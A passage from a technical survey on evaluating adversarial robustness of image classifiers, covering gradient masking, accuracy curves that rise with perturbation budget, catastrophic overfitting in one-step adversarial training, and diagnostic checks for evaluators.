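$$\text{and therefore} \quad R(\epsilon_2) \subseteq R(\epsilon_1)$$

If a network classifies an image correctly under every perturbation in the larger set, it also does so under every perturbation in the smaller set. This holds for any network, as long as the network, images and norm are the same at both budgets.

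A real attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020) notes that certification methods, which prove that no harmful perturbation exists, give lower bounds that are often much too low. Suppose an attack leaves accuracy at 30% with a budget of 4/255 and at 45% with 8/255. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 30%, and the second measurement is at least 15 points too high. The first may also be too high, but the curve doesn't show by how much. The same reasoning applies to the rises that training at a single perturbation size can produce.

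### Overshoot along a fixed direction

The simplest cause of a rise is a step that goes too far. Suppose an attack moves an image a distance $e$ in a fixed direction, and the margin is

$$m(e) = \begin{cases} 2 - 4e & e \leq 1 \\ -2 + 3(e - 1) & e > 1 \end{cases}$$

| Distance $e$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The network misclassifies the image between $e = 0.5$ and about 1.67, and classifies it correctly again beyond that. A one-step attack that always uses its whole budget therefore succeeds with a budget of 1 and fails with a budget of 2, even though the larger budget still allows the perturbation of size 1. A bystander class can overtake the target after a large step in the same way, but here the true class regains the highest score.

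Accuracy over a whole dataset rises if enough images recover in this way. Suppose a second image is misclassified between 0.3 and 1.2 and a third between 0.8 and 3. Full-budget steps then give an accuracy of 0% at a budget of 1, 33% at 1.5, 67% at 2 and 100% at 3.5, although the true accuracy is 0% at all four budgets.

The margin can bend like this because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along a straight line, each logit changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and then the rate changes. The gradient at the clean image gives only the first rate. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the ten logits for one handwritten "4" along the fast gradient sign direction and found clear straight segments joined at bends. However, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of distances, so their example does not show a return to the true class.

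An attack with many steps can turn back when the slope changes if its steps are short enough. In the example above, a step of 2 jumps over the whole stretch of wrong answers, while a step of 0.75 lands inside it. Attacks often set the step size as a fraction of the budget, so their steps are longer at the budgets where overshoot is most likely.

### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, when the model's gradient doesn't help find adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design causes it, and they distinguish three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of non-differentiable steps or numerical errors. Stochastic gradients vary randomly between runs. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations.

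Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attack proposed with the defence left accuracy at 50% with a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding for computing predictions but used a smooth approximation of it for computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015, which shows that the earlier attack had missed harmful perturbations within its budget.

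Masking often makes measured accuracy fall too slowly without making it rise. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares two small CIFAR-10 networks under PGD with 250 steps. As the $L_2$ budget grows from 0.25 to 7.0, accuracy drops from 74.88% to 5.00% for the conventionally trained network, but only from 74.98% to 55.77% for the one trained by reinforcement learning. The paper links this gap to how informative the gradients are. The slower drop is therefore good evidence that PGD works poorly on the reinforcement-learning network, but much weaker evidence that the network has fewer harmful perturbations.

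### The ballot-mark study

The clearest example of rising curves comes from classifiers that read ballots. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained networks to decide from 40-by-50-pixel images whether the oval next to a candidate's name is blank or marked. One greyscale training set contains 42,679 clear examples, and a harder one adds 423,703 artificial marks close to the borderline between the two classes. No real election uses these networks, but the researchers note that misreading even 5% of ovals could change the result of a close race.

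They attacked six models with APGD, a variant of PGD from Croce and Hein. For each model, they picked 500 clear examples each of marks and blanks that it classified correctly. They ran the attack once with cross-entropy and once with the difference between the two logits, a two-class version of the difference of logits ratio. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the models trained on the harder set. SimpleCNN has three convolutional layers, and CaiT is a transformer.

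| Model and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
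| SimpleCNN, logit difference | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 9.0% | 0% |
| CaiT, logit difference | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 9.2% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace a picture with any other picture, so the true accuracy is 0%. Yet under cross-entropy, VGG-16's measured accuracy rises back to 45.3%, although the same attack had already succeeded on every image at 64/255. ResNet-20's measured accuracy rises almost fourfold as the budget grows, even though the attacker could fool it on every image at the smallest budget tested.

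Changing the loss removed both rises. For CaiT, it made almost no difference, so cross-entropy isn't a bad loss in general.

The worst measurement in the study came from a flat accuracy curve, so checking only for rises would have missed it. When ResNet-20 was trained on the clear examples only, cross-entropy attacks with APGD, PGD and a third many-step method left its accuracy at 100% at every budget. When APGD used the logit difference instead, it reduced accuracy to 92.1% at 32/255, 50.0% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255. The one-step fast gradient sign method also reduced accuracy to 0% at the largest budget. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack outperforming a many-step one as a warning sign.

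The one-step attack also provides some evidence of overshoot. It reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained on the harder set to 72.1% with a budget of 4/255, but only to 75.1% with 8/255. The attack's direction comes from the gradient at the clean image and doesn't depend on the budget. Apart from any effect of clipping pixel values to their valid range, at least 3% of the images must therefore have become misclassified at the smaller budget and been classified correctly again at the larger one.

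### How both weights round to zero

Mahmood and colleagues traced the masking to rounding. For one mark, ResNet-20 gave a logit of 49.218 for "mark" and −48.582 for "blank", a margin of 97.8. Softmax turns these into

$$e^{49.218} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{21}, \qquad e^{-48.582} \approx 8.0 \times 10^{-22}$$

A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so adding the second value to the first leaves the first unchanged. The probability of "mark" therefore comes out as exactly 1. The probability of "blank" should be about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which is too small for the format to store at full precision, and it came out as 0.

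The two cross-entropy weights, the true class's probability minus 1 and the other class's probability, are therefore both 0. The attack neither suppresses "mark" nor promotes "blank", even if it uses only the sign of the gradient. The logit difference avoids this problem because its weights are always −1 and +1.

Rounding can also make the two effects unequal without removing both. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059 and a nonzero gradient. The exact suppressing and promoting weights are about $-1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ and $+1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, but Mahmood and colleagues give the rounded probability of "mark" as 0.9999999. With that rounded value, the suppressing weight is hundreds of millions of times larger than the promoting one. If the network's own arithmetic rounds the same way, the attack starts as almost pure suppression, and an analyst could mistake a rounding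 error for a property of the image.

The researchers counted how often the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD. For the ResNet-20 trained on the harder set, it was zero for 23 of 500 clear marks and 156 of 500 blanks, or 17.9% of all the images. Under PGD, this network's accuracy was 16.6% at every budget. The two figures are close, as we would expect if PGD starts from the clean image and cannot move when the gradient there is zero.

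This explains why accuracy might level off, but not why it rises from 16.8% to 64.7% under APGD. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the rises to the difficulty of estimating gradients for these models. Larger budgets may bring larger steps, which move more images to points where the network is confidently correct and the gradient is zero. Recording the share of zero gradients at every step and budget would test this.

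Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report masking in networks with no defence. Very confident networks are common, so the same check is worth running on any classifier with large margins.

Masking also distorts the promotion and suppression scores. A failed attack produces no wrong label to use as the target class, so an analyst would normally leave the image out. At 255/255, that would exclude 45.3% of the images for VGG-16. If the excluded images are mostly those on which the network is most confident, the average scores describe only the images that are easier to attack.

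### Plateaus at 50%

Several curves stay close to 50% accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets. Half the test images were marks and half were blanks. At 16/255, the attacker could make SimpleCNN and CaiT classify every blank as a mark but almost no marks as blanks, so an accuracy of about 50% meant that the model got all the blanks wrong and nearly all the marks right. A little grey may be enough to suggest a mark, while hiding a filled oval requires lightening many dark pixels by a large amount.

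SimpleCNN's accuracy plateaus near 50% for different reasons at different budgets. At 16/255, accuracy is 50.0% with either loss, which suggests that the marks really are harder to change. At 32/255, the logit-difference loss makes the model misclassify the marks too, and accuracy falls to 0%, but with cross-entropy it stays at 49.8%. At the first step, 498 of the 500 marks had a zero gradient, and none of the blanks did. If only those 498 marks stayed correctly classified, accuracy would be exactly 49.8%.

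Scoring only the successful attacks at 16/255 would show "mark" promoted every time and "blank" never. That result would reflect which attacks succeeded at that budget, so the scores need to be separated by true class before averaging.

### Rises after printing and scanning

Mahmood and colleagues also printed attacked blanks on a laser printer, scanned them, passed the scans through a network that removes printing noise, and classified the result. They made the perturbations with the logit difference, so zero gradients weren't the problem here. The table gives the accuracy on 500 blanks. The SVM (support vector machine) is a linear classifier, and Twins is another transformer.

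| Model | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 84.8% | 98.4% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 99.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Twins | 100% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 0% |

Before printing, the ResNet-20 attacks had succeeded on every blank at 4/255. After scanning, accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.6% as the perturbation grew from 16/255 to 32/255, and the SVM did better on slightly attacked blanks than on clean ones. The researchers hadn't expected this, but they point out that the attack didn't account for printing and scanning. It also used only the classifier's weights, not the noise-removing network's. The perturbations were therefore designed for a different system from the one that finally classified the images.

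Chance also affects measured accuracy, because two scans of the same sheet differ. The 0.2-point rise for Twins amounts to one image and could easily be noise. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rises for ResNet-20 (17 images) and the SVM (68 images). Scanning each sheet several times would measure the noise directly.

A better attack would compute the gradient through the noise-removing network and average it over many simulated prints and scans. Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging, called expectation over transformation, against randomised defences. A real attacker could also print versions of the image at several perturbation budgets and keep whichever works, because the same picture can go on every ballot.

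### Reading the curve before changing the attack

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out guidelines that are still standard. They say that if an attack succeeds less often as the perturbation budget grows, the attack is probably flawed, and they recommend increasing the budget until accuracy reaches 0%. They also warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that nobody should follow it without thinking about the particular defence.

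Some robust accuracies are impossible for any network. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. The network then gives every image the same label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class. This limit is 10% for ten equally common classes and 50% for the ballot images. ResNet-20's 64.4% exceeds the 50% limit. VGG-16's 45.3% is below it, but the limit drops to 0% at a budget of 255/255.

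*Keep It Real* (2025) uses a large budget in this way to test defences that compress an image before classifying it. Every model except one failed under PGD with 400 steps, and the paper attributes that model's apparent robustness to gradient masking. It treats failure at large budgets as a sign that robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be real. This is reasonable, but the ballot data include a counterexample. The accuracy of Twins, trained on the harder set, fell to 0% at 8/255 and above with either loss, yet at 4/255 it was 24.3% with cross-entropy and 1.1% with the logit difference.

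If the curve rises, stays flat or breaks one of these limits, the following checks help find the reason. The ones that take the least work come first.

### 1. Change the loss

The analyst should rerun the attack with the logit difference and record how many images have a gradient of exactly zero. If accuracy drops sharply, as it did for ResNet-20, the original loss was at fault. Another test is to divide all the logits by a constant before the softmax, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Dividing by 20 reduces the margin of 97.8 to 4.9 and gives weights of about −0.007 and +0.007. Switching to 64-bit numbers would help less. The small probability would no longer round to 0, but the large one would still round to 1, so the attack would promote "blank" without suppressing "mark".

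With more than two classes, it also makes sense to target each wrong class in turn. Carlini and colleagues say this sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack.

### 2. Add steps and restarts

If doubling the number of steps noticeably increases an attack's success, the attack hasn't converged. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and that using at least 10 random starting points has proved effective. The number of steps should grow with the budget, because an attack with 20 steps of 1/255 can't move any pixel value by more than 20/255. Measured accuracy then levels off at that budget, even if larger perturbations would succeed.

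In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) trained a network on MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5. It reached 80% accuracy under the attack used in training, but a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image plain grey, so the true figure can't be much above 10%. Accuracy fell to 30% when the attack took 1,000 steps of 0.01. It fell to between 14% and 20% when the attack took 2,000 steps and used the gradient itself instead of its sign, which is close to the limit but probably still above it. The same changes to the attack made no significant difference to a network trained with a budget of 0.4.

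*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports these checks for a defence. Accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, PGD eventually succeeded on every image, and extra steps and starting points changed the results only slightly. All of these checks use gradients, so the gradient-free attacks of step 4 are still needed.

### 3. Keep the worst result over all smaller budgets

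A perturbation that worked at a smaller budget is still allowed at a larger one, so the analyst should count each image as misclassified at every budget above the one where an attack first succeeded. Suppose a test has two images, and the attack succeeds on one only at 4/255 and on the other only at 8/255. Measured accuracy is 50% at both budgets, so the curve looks level. Counting the first image as misclassified at 8/255 too gives the correct accuracy of 0% at that budget.

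Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, a study of a small quantum classifier that detects tampering with simulated power-grid data. They call it "attack bookkeeping, not post hoc curve smoothing", and they also keep the separate PGD results. In 5 of 40 runs, PGD found a smaller loss at a larger budget than at a smaller one. The classifier passed all of their checks for masking, so an occasional dip in the attack's strength doesn't prove that gradients are masked. Their PGD used only ten steps and no random restarts, which may be enough to explain the dips.

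Carrying results forward from smaller budgets to larger ones removes the rise in measured accuracy, but the corrected figure can still be too high if the attack is weak. For VGG-16, the correction replaces 45.3% with the true value of 0%. For ResNet-20, it gives at most 16.8% at the larger budgets, although the true value is also 0%. It is therefore best to plot both curves, using the corrected one to report accuracy and the original one to diagnose the attack. Any promotion and suppression scores should be computed from the perturbation carried forward and reported with its actual size.

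The curve can also be drawn by finding the smallest budget that works for each image and counting how many images fall below each value. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses binary search to do this for attacks that need a fixed budget. Accuracy on the resulting curve can't rise with the budget, so the curve's shape isn't evidence that the attack works. Binary search can also miss a budget that works if larger budgets overshoot. For the image misclassified between 0.5 and 1.67, a search from 0 to 4 starts at 2, where the classifier is correct, and moves to larger budgets, where it is also correct. The image would then be recorded as robust up to 4. Testing budgets in increasing order avoids this if the gaps between them are small enough.

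The same rule applies across attacks. If one attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another breaks images 51 to 90, accuracy is 50% under the first and 60% under the second. The average is 55%, but only 10 images withstand both, so robust accuracy is at most 10%. *RobustBench* lists averaging over attacks among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark.

### 4. Try attacks that don't use gradients

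Attacks without gradients should do worse than gradient attacks because they have less information. If they succeed on images where PGD fails, the gradients are probably masked. Options include SPSA and the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. When probabilities round to 1, a method that uses them can't detect any change either, but methods that use logits or labels avoid this problem.

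Another test for gradient masking is to use perturbations made on a different network. On an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding, the original white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but perturbations from a network without the encoding reduced it to 67%. An attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, so the gap was a sign of masking. The improved attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%. Random noise is the weakest test but easy to run, and Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 samples per image.

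Friedewald and colleagues' results are what we would expect if gradients guide the attack properly. Of the 3,200 strongest perturbations in their main test, PGD found 3,198 and SPSA found 2. They also required PGD to succeed at 20 times the largest budget, to find at least as large a loss as SPSA, and to beat random changes. A fourth check required the loss to rise with the budget, but they carried results forward from smaller budgets, which guarantees this, so the check can only catch programming errors. They ran these four checks on one example per model, which is too few to find gradient masking that affects only some inputs.

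### 5. Break accuracy down by class

Measuring accuracy separately for each true class shows whether a plateau comes from errors in one direction, as with the ballots. With more than two classes, a table of true classes against predicted labels also shows whether the attack keeps producing the same wrong label. Comparing the zero-gradient counts for the same classes helps distinguish a class that is hard to attack from one whose gradients have vanished.

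The breakdown can also reveal perturbations that change the correct answer. In Friedewald and colleagues' data, adding a perturbation to an untouched recording is itself tampering, so "tampered" becomes the correct label. At the largest budget, accuracy was 6.5% on a mixture of both classes but 17.5% on recordings that already contained tampering. Large budgets cause the same problem in images. If the perturbation were dark enough, a person would also see a mark on a blank oval, and beyond that budget a fall in accuracy no longer measures adversarial errors.

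## Models that are accurate only at the perturbation size used in training

Adversarial training runs an attack on every training image, so the compute it needs grows with the number of attack steps. Ten-step PGD needs 22 forward and backward passes per batch, while a one-step attack needs only four. But with one-step training, the network can learn to respond to the perturbation as if it were evidence for the true class. Accuracy under the one-step attack then rises, while a many-step attack still succeeds on almost every image.

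### Perturbations that reveal the label

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) trained Inception-v3 on ImageNet with two one-step attacks. One, the fast gradient sign method, uses the correct label. The other steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it doesn't need the correct label. The table gives accuracy when the same attack was used for training and testing.

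| Attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At 8/255, at least 12% of the images were misclassified when clean and classified correctly when attacked, which means the perturbation raised their margin from negative to positive. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. A one-step attack makes a simple, predictable change that depends on the true label, and the network can learn to recognise it. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took many steps.

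*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use true labels. It argues that one-step training naturally causes this, because a step meant to raise the loss can lower it instead. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that starting the attack from a random point, or aiming it at a chosen wrong class, prevented leaking.

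Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that training at one perturbation size made a network robust only at that size, so they drew a random size of up to 16/255 for each image. This didn't protect against many-step attacks. A network trained with the least-likely-class attack was 73.9% accurate under that attack at 16/255, but only 1.5% accurate under its many-step version. A network without adversarial training was 0.7% accurate under the many-step version.

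### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a sudden collapse during one-step training, in which accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
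|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

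Clean accuracy gives no warning, since one of the two collapsed models has the highest in the table.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the training perturbations were too uniform. A single step from the clean image changes each pixel value by the full budget or not at all, so the network is never trained on the sizes in between. In support of this, they found that PGD perturbations contained more of these intermediate values on a collapsed model than on a robust one. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests instead that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the gradient at the starting point predicts changes in the loss more accurately over short distances. The failure at 16/255 fits both explanations, because such a long step pushes the values back to the edge of the budget and lengthens the perturbation.

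Random starts seem to delay the collapse more than they prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. The collapse is also reversible. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to PGD for a few batches whenever it occurred, and the network recovered each time, even without random starts.

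### The loss around one image

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loss around an image changes during one-step training. Early on, the loss rises almost linearly in the attack's direction, and one-step and many-step attacks do about equally well. A few batches before the collapse, the loss surface starts to bend between the clean image and the attacked one, although the network still classifies everything there correctly. The bend then grows until the network misclassifies the region in between, while still classifying the attacked image correctly.

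Suppose a two-class network has the following loss at a distance of $e$ steps of 1/255 along the attack's direction:

$$L(e) = 0.5 + 0.05\,(7e - e^2)$$

| Distance $e$ | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With two classes, the prediction is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.69. The true class has a probability of 0.61 on the clean image and 0.90 at the full budget of 8, so the model classifies both images correctly, but it makes errors at perturbation sizes in between. A one-step attack at 8 reaches a loss of only 0.10, so training on its output does little to correct those errors. PGD with steps of 2 finds an error immediately.

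The image at distance 8 is an abnormal adversarial example, one whose loss the attack lowered instead of raising. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found a few such examples before the collapse, when the network was only slightly distorted. Teymourian and colleagues add that training on them tends to make the distortion worse, which would produce more of them. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), the loss of a collapsed model also peaked in the middle of the perturbation budget. Images with large gradients were the most likely to cause a collapse.

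### Epsilon overfitting

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) had already described models that appear to withstand the largest perturbation but fail at smaller ones. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting. They tested it by adding the one-step perturbation to the image (a positive size) and by subtracting it (a negative size). Subtracting it should lower the loss and strengthen the true class.

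In a model trained at 8/255, one-step accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. The drop at 2/255 only shows that a small attack works, and high accuracy at −2/255 is normal because a negative step should help the true class. The other two results are strange because a larger attack does less damage at 6/255 than a smaller one does at 2/255, and a step that should help the true class causes misclassification at −6/255. The perturbation at −6/255 is within the training limit, but a one-step attack on the clean image would never produce it. The quadratic curve above can't explain the failure at −6/255 because its loss falls steadily in the negative direction, so the real loss surface must bend on both sides of the image.

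The next table gives accuracies for positive sizes on CIFAR-10, again with training at 8/255.

| Training attack | Test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | One step | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| One step | PGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | One step | 70.9% | 64.1% | 50.9% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | PGD | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |

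Clean accuracy after one-step training averaged 83.8%, so the 91.3% at 5/255 is another case of attacked images being easier to classify than clean ones. Accuracy doesn't have to peak exactly at the training size. At 8/255, one-step accuracy averaged 69.7% over three runs and varied a lot between them. But the peak does depend on the training size, since it moved to larger perturbations when Teymourian and colleagues trained with a larger budget.

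Researchers disagree about what the network learns when this happens. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to the trigger of a backdoor. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed model had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. The two accounts are compatible, since a network that can infer the label from the perturbation has less need for features of the object. Adding one image's perturbation to an image of another class would test the trigger explanation. If the perturbation works as a trigger, the network should tend to assign the second image the first image's true class.

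### An early warning from two gradients

Wong and colleagues detect the collapse by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch. This is cheap, but it finds the problem only after it has happened. Teymourian and colleagues propose a measure called PertAlign that can warn of it in advance:

$$\mathrm{PertAlign} = \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x_0, y),\ \nabla_x L(x_0 + \delta, y)\right)$$

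Here $x_0$ is the image at the attack's starting point, including any random noise, and $\delta$ is the one-step perturbation. If the surface is nearly flat or slopes evenly, the two gradients point the same way and the value is close to 1. The measure adds almost no computation, because training already computes the first gradient for the attack and most of the second for updating the weights.

In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under one-step and many-step attacks visibly separated around batch 3,825. With 128 images per batch, that gave about an eighth of an epoch of warning. GradAlign, an older measure that compares the gradients at the clean image and at a randomly shifted copy, began to fall at the same time as PertAlign, so PertAlign's main advantage is that it takes less computation.

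PertAlign detects a change in the gradient's direction but not in its length. If the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), PertAlign drops to 0.98, but if the gradient shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0), PertAlign stays at 1. The loss could therefore be close to its peak while PertAlign is still 1.

*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the perturbations found by a two-step attack became smaller as a model began to collapse, which is another early sign. The attack fooled the model only 16% of the time, but the change in size was informative even when the attack failed.

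### Choosing the step size during training

The remedy proposed by Teymourian and colleagues, also called SORA, tries to step to the peak of the loss instead of past it. If the loss is quadratic along the attack's direction, the best step can be calculated from one trial step of size $\alpha$:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \dfrac{p \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}}$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients before and after the trial step and $p$ is the sign of $g$. In the earlier example, the slope is 0.35 at the clean image and −0.45 at distance 8. The formula gives 8/(1 + 0.45/0.35), or 3.5, which is exactly where the loss peaks.

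In practice, SORA sets the numerator to 0.02 and replaces the fraction with its running average over recent batches. It caps the result at twice the budget, then draws a separate step for each pixel value between 0 and the capped value. With a budget of 8/255, the cap of 16/255 applies until the average fraction falls below about 0.68. When the average is 0.5, the largest step is about 10/255.

The table compares SORA with other methods on one network, PreActResNet-18, at a perturbation size of 8/255. The tissue slides come from PathMNIST, a set of small medical images in nine classes. N-FGSM uses a larger random start and doesn't clip the result to the perturbation budget. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and ELLE penalises curvature in the loss. The accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of attacks.

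| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Tissue slides, clean | Tissue slides, attacked | Passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 82.6% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 1.0% | 4 |
| N-FGSM | 79.1% | 44.0% | 74.9% | 1.9% | 4 |
| NuAT | 75.1% | 45.9% | 82.7% | 10.4% | 6 |
| ELLE | 83.7% | 40.6% | 79.8% | 34.6% | 5 |
| SORA | 79.9% | 43.8% | 84.9% | 35.5% | 4 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.8% | 42.3% | 83.5% | 40.8% | 6 |
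| PGD, 10 steps | 79.4% | 46.2% | 77.6% | 50.7% | 22 |

SORA avoided collapse on all the convolutional networks and datasets tested, while using little compute and memory. ELLE took about twice as long to train and used three times as much memory. Other fast methods were more robust in some tests. NuAT beat SORA on CIFAR-10 here, and ELLE beat it on the tissue slides with another network, SENet-18, by 39.9% to 34.8%. Two-step PGD was also about 5 points more robust than SORA on the tissue slides, with 50% more passes, so the compute saved by a one-step method may not justify the lost robustness on difficult data.

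Teymourian and colleagues emphasise that SORA works with the same settings everywhere, but they chose two of those settings using the tissue slides. Raising the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD on those images from 45.6% to 19.9%. The results on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, are better evidence that the settings generalise, because the team did no further tuning for them. With a budget of 3/255, SORA reached 47.1% accuracy on TissueMNIST under AutoAttack, close to N-FGSM's 48.2%.

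The benefit of the random variation in step size is also unclear. On the tissue slides, removing it lowered accuracy under PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy to 17.2%. Avoiding steps that are too long therefore seems to matter more than random variation on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive step stayed at its upper limit for almost all of training, so the random variation may matter more there.

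### How to recognise such a model

To test for this failure, an evaluator can compute the sign of the gradient once for each clean image, then measure accuracy at many perturbation sizes in both directions, for example from −16/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255. In a model without the failure, accuracy should fall steadily as the positive size grows and stay near or above clean accuracy at small negative sizes. Warning signs are accuracy above the clean level at a positive size, a recovery after a drop, and failure at a small negative size. A large negative step can overshoot in any curved model, so it helps to run the same scan on a model trained with many-step PGD for comparison.

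The perturbation sizes tested must be close together. For the collapsed model above, testing only 5/255, 9/255, 13/255 and 17/255 would give accuracies of 91%, 58%, 49% and 41%. Accuracy falls as the perturbation grows, as it should, and only a comparison with the clean accuracy reveals the problem. Also testing 3/255 shows the drop to 38%.

Even a fine scan of perturbation sizes can't replace a many-step attack. The Inception-v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues trained with the least-likely-class attack was between 73% and 75% accurate at all four sizes they tested, yet many-step attacks broke it. An evaluation should therefore run PGD at several budgets, including small ones, with steps much shorter than the budget. At 3/255, the gap between one-step and PGD accuracy was 38 points for the collapsed model and less than half a point for the model trained with ten-step PGD.

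Promotion and suppression scores should also use the many-step perturbations, because a one-step attack on a collapsed model can raise the true class's logit more than any other logit. A floor on negative suppression scores would hide this increase, as it can for single regions.

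## Defending a classifier by masking or reweighting vulnerable features

If a perturbation works through particular hidden units, a defender can try switching those units off. Xu and colleagues tested this on ResNet by setting ten units in the last convolutional stage to zero. They chose units that attacks changed strongly and that matched a recognisable concept. The table compares this mask with a mask of ten random units and with no mask, on 1,000 test images under PGD.

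| | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sensitive units masked | 75.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 33.6% |
| Ten random units masked | 77.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| No mask | 78.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 15.7% |

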